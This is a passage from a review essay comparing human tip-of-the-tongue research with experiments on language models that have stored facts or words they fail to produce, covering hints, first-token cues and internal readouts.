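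In this experiment, coarse information about the answer (that the author writes in Spanish) determines which person the model names. If that information were irrelevant, the swap would have had no effect, and if the swap had only damaged the activations, Claude would probably not have named a French author. But any famous author in the right language would have been correct, so the experiment shows that a category can guide a model to one of its members, as also happens when a model lists examples, but not that the model needs a category to recall one particular item. Testing that would require a question that has a single answer, such as who wrote a certain novel, and doesn't mention the author's language.

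### Recall or a plausible guess

A model can use coarse information to choose a correct answer without recalling anything about the person it is asked about. For example, it may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact about the author, or only because the name sounds Swedish.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM to separate these cases. They counted an answer as recall only if it was correct, concerned a well-known subject, appeared among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the question, and had no obvious clue in the wording. For answers based on clues, which they call heuristics, they used invented names, since a model can't have stored facts about them. They classed an answer as guesswork if it was of the right kind but did not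 recur often enough across the rewordings. The last group was ordinary text where the next words don't state a fact.

They then repeated the blocking experiment of Geva and colleagues on each group separately. For GPT-2 XL, the largest drops in the predicted word's probability were roughly as follows:

| Type of prediction | Subject blocked | Relation or other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 15–45% |
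| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

The subject mattered much more than the relation when the model recalled a fact, but the relation mattered slightly more when the model guessed using heuristics. This makes sense because the relation is enough to produce an answer of the right kind, such as a country, but the model needs stored information about the subject to identify the right one. The subject's small effect on the guesses is not very surprising, since they include habits such as answering "London" for anyone's birthplace, whatever the person's name.

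Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the 1,209 facts Geva and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL probably allowed the model to rely on heuristics, and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorized. They suggest that Geva and colleagues' figures average recall and guesswork together. If so, the average would make the relation, and with it the category, look more important for recall than it is.

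The sorting is imperfect because the filters detect whether a clue is present but can't tell whether the model used it, and some doubtful cases were included. The results also depended on how probable the predictions were within each group, so part of the difference between recall and guesswork could reflect confidence. But the groups do differ inside the model. A small classifier identified which of the four types a prediction was in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, using only measurements of how much each layer contributed at three positions in the text.

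The later experiments with dated facts avoid one of these problems because Niwa and colleagues kept only subjects for which the model gave different correct answers for at least two different years. Guessing from the sound of "Cristiano Ronaldo" would not explain why a model answers Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The additive routes they found therefore probably contribute to recall, at least when the model has to choose among several stored answers of the same kind.

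## What people know about a word they cannot produce

Most of these experiments on language models looked at correct answers, but much of what psychologists know about partial recall in people comes from failures, especially the tip-of-the-tongue state. In this state, someone cannot produce a word but feels sure of knowing it and close to recalling it. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe how one of them recognized an actor across the aisle on a flight and could list his films and even some of his characters, but at first could not think of the name Duvall. According to Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, this happens to people about once a week, and more often as they get older.

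The tip-of-the-tongue state differs from ignorance because the person feels sure of knowing the word. It also differs from a feeling of knowing, the judgment that one would recognize the answer, because it includes a sense that the word is about to come. James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, told participants that being able to recognize an answer was not enough to count as a tip-of-the-tongue state. A person can be wrong about knowing the word, so researchers usually check afterwards whether the person had the right one in mind.

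### Letters, syllables and similar words

Brown and McNeill reported the first experiment on these states in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966). They read the definitions of 49 rare words to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students. The definition of "sextant", for example, described a navigational instrument for measuring angles, especially the height of the sun, moon and stars at sea. Students in a tip-of-the-tongue state wrote down their guesses at the word's first letter and number of syllables, and any other words that came to mind, sorted into those similar in sound and those similar in meaning. Brown and McNeill then read out the word, and the students noted whether it was the one they had been looking for.

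This definition put nine students in the state. They thought of words with similar meanings, such as "astrolabe", "compass" and "protractor", and words with similar sounds, such as "secant", "sextet" and "sexton". Students reported 360 states across all the definitions. Brown and McNeill could score 233 of them, in which the student recalled the missing word or recognized it when the experimenters read it out. In those 233 states, students listed 224 words of similar sound and 95 of similar meaning.

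| | Right first letter | Right number of syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Students' direct guesses | 57% | 57% |
| Words of similar sound | 49% | 48% |
| Words of similar meaning | 8% | 20% |

Brown and McNeill used the words of similar meaning as a baseline for guessing, since they came from students in the same state but had no particular reason to share the missing word's form. The baseline seems reasonable for first letters but too low for syllables. The missing word had three syllables in 99 of the 233 states, so a student who always wrote "three" would have been right 42% of the time. The students beat that figure by 15 percentage points, compared with 37 points over Brown and McNeill's baseline.

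The 57% for first letters is also doubtful. Brown and McNeill report that students guessed the letter correctly in 42% of the 138 states that ended in recognition, 56% of the 36 in which they recalled the intended word before hearing it, and 66% of the 59 in which they recalled a different word they had been looking for. That is 117 correct guesses out of 233, or 50%, which is still far above 8%. The breakdown suggests that people know more about a word's form when they are closer to recalling it.

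Among students who couldn't recall a word, Brown and McNeill asked for guesses only from those in a tip-of-the-tongue state. In *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, Koriat and Lieblich (1974) tested another 56 people and also asked for guesses from those who were not in the state. They broadly replicated the original findings, but accuracy varied greatly between kinds of tip-of-the-tongue state, and people had some partial information even when they said they did not know the word.

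*On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience* (Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary, 2023) poses a more serious challenge. Scientific American reports that, averaged across several of their experiments, people guessed the first letter correctly about 11% of the time in a tip-of-the-tongue state and 8% otherwise, but believed their guess was right 58% of the time in the state and 7% otherwise. Their guesses about sounds and syllables were no more accurate in the state than outside it.

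Part of the gap between 11% and 57% may come from which tip-of-the-tongue states the researchers counted. Brown and McNeill left out those in which the student neither recalled nor recognized the word, and a student who had guessed "s" may have been more willing to accept "sextant". Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, counted every state their participants reported, and found about 20% correct first letters when people had seen only an unrelated word as a cue. Brown and McNeill's 36 states in which students recalled the intended word unaided are better evidence, because hearing the word could not have influenced them. People probably know part of a word's form shortly before they recall it, but feeling sure of the first letter is weak evidence that it is right.

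There is also some evidence that people know how the missing word ends. In Brown and McNeill's experiment, when the missing word ended in a suffix, 30 of the 93 similar-sounding words people gave had the same last three letters as it, compared with 5 of 130 when it did not. A definition might give away a suffix, as "a person who collects stamps" suggests "-ist", but the words of similar meaning showed no such pattern. *Within word structure in the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (1975), based on 101 partial recalls from a study of 259 students, also concludes that guessing could not explain how often people recalled common groups of letters at the ends of words.

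### Grammatical gender

People can also know the grammatical gender of a word they cannot produce. Every Italian noun is masculine or feminine, and for objects and abstract things the gender is arbitrary. For example, "sasso" (masculine) and "pietra" (feminine) both mean "stone". Someone who knows a missing word's gender therefore knows something about the word that they could not have worked out from its meaning.

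Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett (1997), in *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues*, gave 60 students in Trieste definitions of 54 Italian nouns, half of them masculine. Students who could not produce a word guessed its gender, its number of syllables and as many letters as they could. They then saw the word and said whether they knew it and had been thinking of it. Their gender guesses were right 84% of the time when they said yes or had since found the word themselves, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, when they said no.

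Students might have been more willing to accept a word whose gender matched their guess. But if this bias alone had produced the 84%, the words they rejected would have matched their guesses only about 35% of the time.

An Italian noun's ending often reveals its gender, but students did almost as well (80%) on the 17 words whose endings were no help, which suggests they were not just working out the gender from a remembered ending. They also got 80% right when they had reported nothing correct about the word's letters or syllables. This is strong evidence that people can access a particular word without its sound. Such access goes well beyond category information, because knowing that something is a stone would not tell an Italian speaker whether the missing word was "sasso" (masculine) or "pietra" (feminine).

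### Why the sound is missing

Many theories of speech explain this by dividing word production into two stages. In Willem Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer's version, a speaker first selects a lemma, an abstract entry that specifies the word's meaning and grammar, and then retrieves a lexeme, which specifies its sound. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the speaker has selected the lemma but can't retrieve the lexeme. The Italian results fit this well, since gender belongs to the lemma, but they don't prove that the stages always occur in this order. Gender and sound might be linked to the meaning separately, so that a speaker could retrieve either without the other. To rule this out, researchers would also have to check whether people sometimes know the sounds of a word but not its gender.

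The transmission-deficit theory, which Deborah Burke, Donald MacKay and colleagues published in 1991, explains why the second stage fails. The connections between a word and its sounds grow stronger when people use the word and weaker with disuse and age. If they are too weak, they pass on too little activation to retrieve the whole sound. Meaning is less vulnerable because it has many connections that converge on the same word, while each sound usually depends on a single one. This would explain why people get stuck on rare words and words they have not used recently, and why they do so more often in old age even though their vocabulary does not shrink.

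However, age may matter less than the theory suggests. *Impact of knowledge and age on tip-of-the-tongue rates* reports that older adults had more tip-of-the-tongue states than younger ones but also knew more of the answers. People who know more words have more words they can fail to retrieve, and after controlling for knowledge, the researchers found no significant difference between the age groups.

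According to a rival theory, a wrong word blocks the right one, as when someone looking for "sextant" keeps thinking of "sextet". It often feels that way, and James and Burke cite an earlier study by Burke and colleagues in which people took considerably longer to resolve tip-of-the-tongue states when a wrong word kept coming back. But Burke and colleagues think the wrong word becomes active because the person has failed to retrieve the right one, and that it then delays recovery without having caused the failure.

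### Do similar sounds help or block?

The two theories make opposite predictions about how encountering a similar-sounding word affects someone's search for a word. If rival words block retrieval, the similar word should make the target word harder to recall. If the connections to the target word's sounds are too weak, the similar word should help by activating some of those sounds.

In 1989, Gregory Jones appeared to find blocking, in which a similar word interferes with recall of the right one. He gave people a definition along with another word, such as "axial" when the answer was "alchemy", and they reported more tip-of-the-tongue states when that word sounded like the answer than when it was unrelated. But this increase doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval got worse. The additional states could come from people who would otherwise have recalled the word or from people who would otherwise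 have had no idea, and Jones did not report how many answers were correct, which would have helped distinguish the two.

Meyer and Bock repeated the experiment with 411 students. Their cues that sounded similar to the answer had the same first sound, number of syllables and stress. Students gave 1,013 correct answers with these cues, 951 with cues with similar meanings and 917 with unrelated ones. In a second experiment, 348 students saw the cue only if they had failed to answer from the definition alone. They then recalled 108 words with cues that sounded similar, 49 with cues with similar meanings and 28 with unrelated ones.

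Meyer and Bock also found what had probably gone wrong in Jones's study. He had used different definitions for each type of cue, while they had paired every definition with every type. When they returned to his pairings, similar-sounding cues again seemed to hurt recall. But the second experiment had already shown that the definitions Jones had paired with similar-sounding words were harder before anyone saw a cue. They produced an average of 43.5 correct answers each, compared with 74 for those he had paired with unrelated words.

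People who know that a cue might resemble the answer can use it to guess, for example by trying words with the same first letter. James and Burke therefore disguised their cues. In one experiment, 18 young and 18 older adults answered general-knowledge questions. Whenever they could not answer, they read ten words aloud and rated how hard each was to pronounce, supposedly as a separate task. For half of the questions, five of the ten words shared some sounds with the answer. They then saw the question again. The table gives the percentage of missing words that people eventually recalled:

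| First response | Age group | Five words shared sounds | No words shared sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tip of the tongue | Young | 69.7% | 47.5% |
| On the tip of the tongue | Older | 73.6% | 57.8% |
| Don't know | Young | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Don't know | Older | 7.3% | 8.4% |

The shared sounds helped only people who were in a tip-of-the-tongue state. This suggests that participants were not guessing from the list, since the sounds should then also have helped those who said they did not know the answer. Nobody reported using the words as hints, either. Most of the helpful words began with a different sound from the answer. For "abdicate", they included "indigent" and "truncate". Sounds other than the first can therefore help, although James and Burke cite later work that found larger effects when words shared the first syllable.

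These results favor weak connections over blocking as the explanation. They also suggest that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state have already selected a particular word, because a few shared sounds would otherwise help little. Tulving and Pearlstone's students needed the name of a category to recall words they had missed altogether, but a person who has just heard the definition of "sextant" already knows the category and much more. A reminder of part of the word's sound helps that person more than another word of similar meaning does.

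### Missing the word, or missing the meaning

In the standard tip-of-the-tongue state, people know a word's full meaning but cannot recall its form. Knowing what "sextant" means involves much more than knowing that it is a navigational instrument, since compasses and astrolabes are too. By contrast, someone who could access only the category would know that the answer was a French city but could not describe it well enough to distinguish Lyon from Marseille.

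The usual experiments can't easily detect this second state because they give people the word's meaning in a definition. Ball (2025), in *Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval*, notes that questions and pictures create a similar difficulty. Brown and McNeill's explanation of their results has the same limitation. They imagined a mental card index in which someone looks up "navigation", "instrument" and "geometry" and finds the cards for "compass", "astrolabe" and "sextant", with the word on the last card only partly legible. This resembles a search that starts from a category, but the three features the person looks up came from the definition.

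Koriat and Nussinson (2014) argue in *What Do We Know When We Forget?* that the partial information people can access depends on what they are trying to retrieve. People tend to recall fragments of a word's sound when they are looking for the word that fits a definition, and fragments of its meaning when they have the word and are trying to remember what it means.

An anecdote in Koriat, Levy-Sadot and colleagues (2003), *What Do We Know About What We Cannot Remember?*, combines both kinds of fragment. A couple were trying to remember the name of a restaurant where they had eaten once. At first the wife knew only that it was a composer's name, and she suggested "Beethoven". The husband thought it began with M and settled on "Mozart". The restaurant was called "Amadeus", so the husband's answer was wrong but identified the right composer.

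Koriat and colleagues studied this in the laboratory by teaching 60 students a Hebrew translation for each of 48 made-up words that were supposed to be Somali. The made-up words meant nothing by themselves, so anything students knew about a forgotten translation had to come from memory. Each translation was clearly good or bad, strong or weak, or active or passive, and students who could not recall one judged it on the relevant scale. For example, some could not recall "feather" but judged that it meant something weak.

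The 30 students tested after ten minutes recalled 49.7% of the translations, and the other 30, tested after a week, recalled 19.2%. But the two groups' judgments about the words they could not recall were about equally accurate. On a scale from 1 to 4, both groups rated words from the "good", "strong" or "active" end about 0.3 points higher than words from the opposite end.

This looks like coarse knowledge outlasting recall of the specific word, but the two groups judged different sets of words. The words forgotten after a week included many that students would have recalled after ten minutes, and students may have remembered more about these than about words forgotten within ten minutes. Koriat and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to explain the result.

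The effect was also small. In a second experiment, 60 students chose between two options and were right 56.2% of the time. Assuming they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the attribute, they knew it for only about 12% of the missing words. Students who first answered "don't know" but then had to choose were right 57.2% of the time, so people can retain some of a word's meaning without realizing it. Wrong answers also reflected some of the missing word's meaning. Students sometimes said "happy" when the answer was "health", and their errors in the first experiment matched the right word in this way 208 times, compared with about 128 expected by chance.

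Several other studies show that people can know part of the meaning of an item they can't produce, but some come closer to the second pattern than others. Yavuz and Bousfield (1959) reported that people who had forgotten the translation of a Turkish word could still judge whether it was good or bad. As in Koriat and colleagues' experiments, this is partial knowledge of meaning, but "something good" is not a category like "city". Lovelace (1987) reported that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state for a name could give the country or language associated with it. That is closer to "a French city", but they may also have known exactly who or what they were trying to name. The same is true of Yarmey (1973), in which people who could not name a celebrity from a photograph could often give the person's profession.

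Durso and Shore (1991) studied the reverse case, in which people see a word but have only incomplete knowledge of its meaning. Participants made accurate judgments about the meanings of rare words even when they said they did not know the words.

A 1979 study by Nelson, Fehling and Moore-Glascock tested for categories more directly. People learned pairs such as "12" and "hates". When they later failed to recall a word, they still found it easier to learn a new pair that replaced it with a related word, whether more general or more specific. Someone who had forgotten "dog", for example, might more easily learn "animal" or "collie" in its place. Some category information had therefore survived, but the benefit for more specific words suggests that other information had too.

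## When a language model has the answer but cannot produce it

When a language model cannot produce the right word, it usually produces another just as fluently, so its failures do not look like a person's tip-of-the-tongue state. The model may never have learned the right word, or it may have stored the word and failed to produce it. In the second case, the word is, in Tulving's terms, available but not accessible. Researchers have to tell these cases apart before they can ask what information about a word remains when recall fails.

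### Words that models recognize but do not name

Xia and colleagues adapted Brown and McNeill's experiment for language models. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, leaving out proper names and definitions that gave away part of the answer. They had a language model reword each definition so that the tested models could not simply recognize a dictionary entry. They tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1.

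Each model made 21 attempts at each word, one using its most likely answer and 20 using answers randomly sampled from its probabilities. A word counted as a failure only if neither it nor an acceptable synonym appeared in any attempt. A failure doesn't prove that the model could never produce the word. If a model would produce a word 10% of the time, the chance of missing it in all 20 random attempts is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

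The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and on 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design. The models then had to pick each word from four options, shown in four different orders. A failed word counted as recognized if the model picked it at least three times and as unrecognized if it picked it at most once. Recognized failures outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English (1,779 against 159 over the six models) and by 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

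These ratios depend heavily on the test. They fell to 5.7 and 3.2 when the wrong options were closer in meaning to the definition. When Xia and colleagues also required a correct definition of the word, in four of the models, the ratios fell to 3.9 and 1.7. The strictest count treats a word as unrecognized if the model failed either test or gave an unclear result. On that count, recognized words still outnumbered unrecognized ones by 1.7 to 1 in English, but not in Chinese, where they were the minority. A model can also pass a four-option test by working out which option fits, as the experiment with decoys showed, so better evidence has to come from words that the model produces itself.

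### What a first letter adds

After Qwen2.5-72B had answered "isolationism" 21 times, Xia and colleagues told it that the word began with "u". It then produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It produced the word in none of 20 new attempts without the hint, and never when given a wrong letter. When asked about its own state after the failure, it had replied that it did not know the word.

Few cases were this clear, but the hint worked on a large scale. The table shows how many of the words the models had failed to produce were produced at least once in another round of attempts. In Chinese, the hint was the word's first character.

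| Further attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The first row is the right baseline because the researchers had selected words that never appeared in 21 attempts, and some were bound to appear with more attempts, even without a hint. Over this baseline, a correct hint added 50.3 percentage points in English and 29.8 in Chinese, and it helped all six models in both languages. The models did worse with a wrong hint than with no hint, presumably because they treated it as correct and ruled out the right word.

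The hint might only have shown the models which of several equally good answers the researchers wanted. To check this, three annotators reviewed the English failures and judged by majority vote that 330 of 640 definitions fitted just one word. The gain on those definitions was 50.5 points, almost the same as on the rest.

A correct first letter also helped the models produce many of the words that they had failed to recognize. In English, it raised production of these words from 3.8% to 49.1%, compared with a rise from 11.9% to 62.8% for recognized words. In James and Burke's experiment, by contrast, shared sounds hardly helped people who had said they did not know the word. Either the recognition test misses many words that the models have stored, or a first letter lets a model work out a word that it had not been close to producing.

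### Retrieving the word or searching for one that fits

On one account, the definition has already made "unilateralism" a strong candidate, and the letter adds enough support for the model to produce it. On the other, the model searches the words it knows that begin with "u" for one that fits the definition, and "unilateralism" was not a strong candidate before the model received the letter.

Xia and colleagues tried to separate these accounts by giving the models hints for other words. They first paired definitions with invented words and gave the models the first letter or character of each invented word. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they were not assembling letters to fit the hint. But this result does not rule out a search among real words, which would also miss invented ones, and the prompt had asked for a real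 word.

The second target was a decoy, a real word that partly fitted the definition but was not an acceptable answer. The models produced the decoy for 14% to 21% of the English definitions when given its first letter, and the right word for 53% to 73% of the same definitions when given the right word's first letter. Part of this gap came from the scoring, which accepted synonyms of the right word but only one form of the decoy. On definitions with a single acceptable answer, the models still produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English, and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

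A constrained search predicts this too, because the right word fits the definition better. A more telling comparison uses only decoys that fit about as well as the right word. In English, the models then produced the right word in 61.8% of cases and the decoy in 32.9%, which is hard to explain if they were only searching for a word that fits. However, the comparison used only 44 definitions, and the plausible range for the difference is 8 to 48 percentage points. The right word may also have appeared more often than the decoy near similar phrases in the training text. In Chinese, the two rates were nearly the same (32.0% and 30.8%).

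Xia and colleagues therefore leave the question open, and say that settling it would take a readout that finds the right word inside the model before the hint. Both accounts require the model to have stored the word, so the results support availability in Tulving's sense, which requires only that some cue can bring the word back. They provide less evidence about how close the model was to producing the word without the cue. Xia and colleagues also told the models that the letter was a hint, whereas James and Burke did not tell their participants that they were getting hints.

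### Starting the answer to a factual question

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a different kind of cue. They wrote the first token of the right answer into the model's response and let the model continue from there. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. Their main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the cue would have been the whole answer.

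Giving the first token as a cue corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors, depending on the model. For all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40% and 50%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. The cue also made some right answers wrong, though every model gained more than three right answers for each one it lost.

The gain depended on which opening the model was given. A random token made every model less accurate. In two Llama models, the wrong token that the model gave the highest probability lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points on questions where the right token raised it by 9 to 23. A neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") made no real difference.

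The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the correct first token high. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, and 30% when it had ranked below the first thousand. In Llama-3.1-8B, 43% of the errors had a correct first token among the model's candidates, meaning the tokens that together made up 95% of its probability. In those cases, the cue mostly helped the model choose between candidates. The other 57% had no correct first token among the candidates, and the cue still corrected 40% of them.

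That last group is the interesting one, but it is also where the cue could most easily lead to a correct guess rather than recall. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without remembering anything about those Games.

### A right start against an equally likely wrong one

Sok and colleagues tested whether models used more than the clue a correct first token provides, by comparing correct first tokens with wrong ones that should have been equally good clues. They took questions for which none of the model's candidate first tokens was correct, sorted them into seven answer types, such as person, location and date, and paired questions of the same type. They gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of the question's own answer and once with the first token of the paired question's answer.

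Suppose the answer to one question is Paris and the answer to its partner is London. "P" is then the right cue for the first question and the wrong cue for the second, and the reverse is true of "L". Some tokens lead to the same ending whatever the question, as "Leon" tends to become "Leonardo", but these effects cancel out because each token serves once as the right cue and once as the wrong one. The main comparison also used only questions for which the model had given the two starts similar probabilities, with one at most 2.7 times as probable as the other.

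Whether the model changed its answer was no guide to the right start. In the four models tested, the right cue changed 60% to 83% of the answers and the wrong cue 63% to 89%. Sok and colleagues looked instead at how confidently the model continued, which they measured by the average entropy of its predictions. The entropy at each step is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

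This modest but consistent preference must come from something in the question, but it doesn't have to come from the specific answer. Lyon and Osaka are both locations, and both are cities under the finer types that the researchers tried with Llama-3.1-8B. A model that had retrieved only "a French city" might continue "Ly" more confidently than "Os". Matching the probability of the two starts reduces this problem, since such a model should also give "Ly" a higher probability to begin with, but it doesn't remove it. The preference may therefore partly reflect category information at a finer level than the experiment controlled for.

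The models could not use this preference to correct themselves. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question 36 times, starting with a different letter or digit each time, and at least one answer was correct for 64% of the questions. But when the model chose among these answers by its own probabilities, accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When its original answer had begun with the wrong character, the model continued from the right character more confidently than from most others, but it was more confident than it had been with its original start in only 40% of cases.

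### Why letters did not help with other facts

Xia and colleagues seem to contradict this. They also gave four models first-letter hints on 300 facts that did not involve word definitions. With the correct hints, the models produced only 2.0% of the answers they had failed to give but recognized, compared with 1.3% with wrong hints.

The choice of facts probably explains most of this. Of the 300 questions, 120 asked for capitals, 90 for chemical elements and 90 for the product of two two-digit numbers. Each model failed on 96 to 101 questions. Xia and colleagues do not break the failures down by kind, but every model's total was slightly above the number of multiplication questions, so most of the failures were probably multiplications. A model can calculate a product without having stored it, and knowing how the answer begins does little to help with the calculation.

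The form of the cue also matters. The first token averaged three to four characters in Sok and colleagues' English questions, so it usually revealed more than one letter. They found that a single letter alone at the start of the response can mislead a model, because models normally write a name in larger pieces. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points with single-letter cues. Given "G", for example, it answered Gore Vidal instead of George Carlin. When the researchers instead let the model pick any token beginning with the right character, exact matches with the right answer rose from 50.0% to 60.5%. A letter can therefore help a model recall ordinary facts, and the result on Xia and colleagues' 300 questions is better evidence about arithmetic than about facts in general.

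### Facts that models have stored but do not recall

Cues show that a model can reach an answer with help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to determine more directly whether a fact was stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were among the strongest models available at the time.

For each fact, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and asked it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about it. They then asked four ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these ran in the same direction as the text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two ran in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The model answered each question eight times, and its score was

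$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers to question $q$ and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the score exceeded one half on either task with the passage. They counted it as known only if the score exceeded one half on all four questions without it.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

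Part of the gap between storage and recall follows from the definitions. A fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as unknown after one failure out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four questions would count as knowing only $0.9^4$, or 66%, of the facts. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even on the questions that followed the direction of the text.

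GPT-5 recalled the answers to 74.0% of the reverse questions. The test for storage covered only the forward direction, so the models may never have stored the link from the club to the band. Calderon and colleagues think the models had stored it, because in multiple-choice tests they did no worse on the reverse questions than on the others, and nine of the 13 did better. The wrong options were of the same type as the right one, so knowing that the answer was a band would not have been enough. A simpler explanation is that a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can recall where Oasis first played and compare that with the question, which requires only the forward link.

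Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* (2025) measures stored knowledge differently, by how often a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. According to Sok and colleagues' summary, the study found that a model sometimes ranked a correct answer first but did not produce it despite many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. It resembles recognition without recall, because the researchers have to supply the answer before the model can score it.

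Models also recalled many more facts when they could write out their reasoning first. In the models built for reasoning, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of those classed as not stored. It helped most with rare facts and reverse questions, where recall was weakest. Each question concerned a single fact and left little to deduce, so they conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. They concede that deduction would produce a similar difference if a model that lacks a fact also tends to lack the related facts needed to infer it.

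Other results support this. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, thinking step by step recovered more of the failed words than trying again did, by 31.1 percentage points in English but only 5.8 in Chinese. Sok and colleagues found that reasoning and the first-token cue tended to correct the same errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of 16 attempts with reasoning was right for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors.

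One reason may be that a model gives itself cues. Calderon and colleagues cite *Thinking to Recall*, a 2026 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, which attributes the benefit partly to the extra computation and partly to the model writing down related facts that prime the answer. People also recall names by going over what they know about a person, but a model has to do this in text.

### The right answer in the middle layers

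Xia and colleagues had no readout of the right word before any hint. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) provide one for factual questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which shares its main title with Sok and colleagues' separate study. They gave eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each, on facts such as where a person was born. When a model was about to begin a wrong answer, they searched its middle and later layers for the first token of the right answer.

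The right token counted as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight decoys. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, so the right token could not score highest merely because the answer was a city. The right token was readable in 23% to 42% of failures with the logit lens and in 27% to 31% with a trained probe. A control probe trained on random labels reached 10% to 15%, about what picking one of nine tokens at random would give.

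So in a minority of failures, the model had information that favored the right answer over others of the same kind. That information may still have been coarse, because a model that had only narrowed the answer to "a Polish city" would rank Warsaw above Chicago and Lima. The readouts also disagreed about which failures were readable, and the two just mentioned agreed with a third, the tuned lens, on only 10% to 16% of them.

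Why did the model choose a different token? Its final score for a token is the product of the final vector $h$ and that token's direction in the unembedding matrix. The right token $a$ therefore loses to its strongest rival $b$ when the margin

$$M = h \cdot W_U[a] - h \cdot W_U[b]$$

is negative. Ruscio and Thompson changed $h$ so that it pointed as far in the direction of the right token as it typically does when the model answers correctly. The right token then came first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after random changes of the same size.

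This result shows how a model selects tokens, but it is little evidence of what the model has stored. The researchers supplied the right answer themselves, and the same change would promote a token the model knew nothing about. Consistent with this, when Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures by their original margin, using the logit lens to measure readability, the readable ones recovered 7 to 16 points less often. The right first token also led to a fully correct answer in only 31% to 38% of failures, similar to the share that Sok and colleagues corrected by writing the token into the response.

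A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the models had stored the facts. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases in which it answered a question correctly with one prompt layout and wrongly with another. They copied the vector from about three-quarters of the way through the successful run into the failing one. This ranked the correct token first in 56% to 89% of cases, while a vector from a different question did so in at most 12%. The model had produced these answers itself, so it had stored the facts, but whether it could access them depended on the layout. The method cannot detect stored facts that the model doesn't recall in any layout.

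Cárdenas Piepereit searched the internal vectors of three small models for the names of 200 objects after giving the models a description of each. One test compared the vector after the description with the vectors for the object's name and ten other names. Another inserted the vector into a prompt that contained nothing about the object and measured whether the name became more likely. Both tests found information about the name in all three models. In the second test, vectors from descriptions of similar objects raised the name's probability less, so the vectors contained more than the object's general category.

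This evidence is weaker than it looks because the effect was clearest when Cárdenas Piepereit pasted in the vectors for every word of the description, which comes close to giving the model the description itself. The effect was weak with the vector from a single position halfway through the model.

Cárdenas Piepereit selected objects that a model could not name but whose description it could pick out, and tested whether a description and its paraphrase still produced similar vectors. In the largest model, Phi-3-mini, the vectors were about as similar as for objects it could name, though one estimate of the uncertainty did not rule out that they were less similar. In SmolLM2-1.7B they were less similar, but this depended on the details of the analysis, and Qwen2-0.5B gave no clear answer. So the study does not establish that small models keep a stable representation of objects they fail to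 name.

### Whether the wrong answers were of the right kind

These experiments show that something often survives a failure to answer. They were not designed to show whether category information does.

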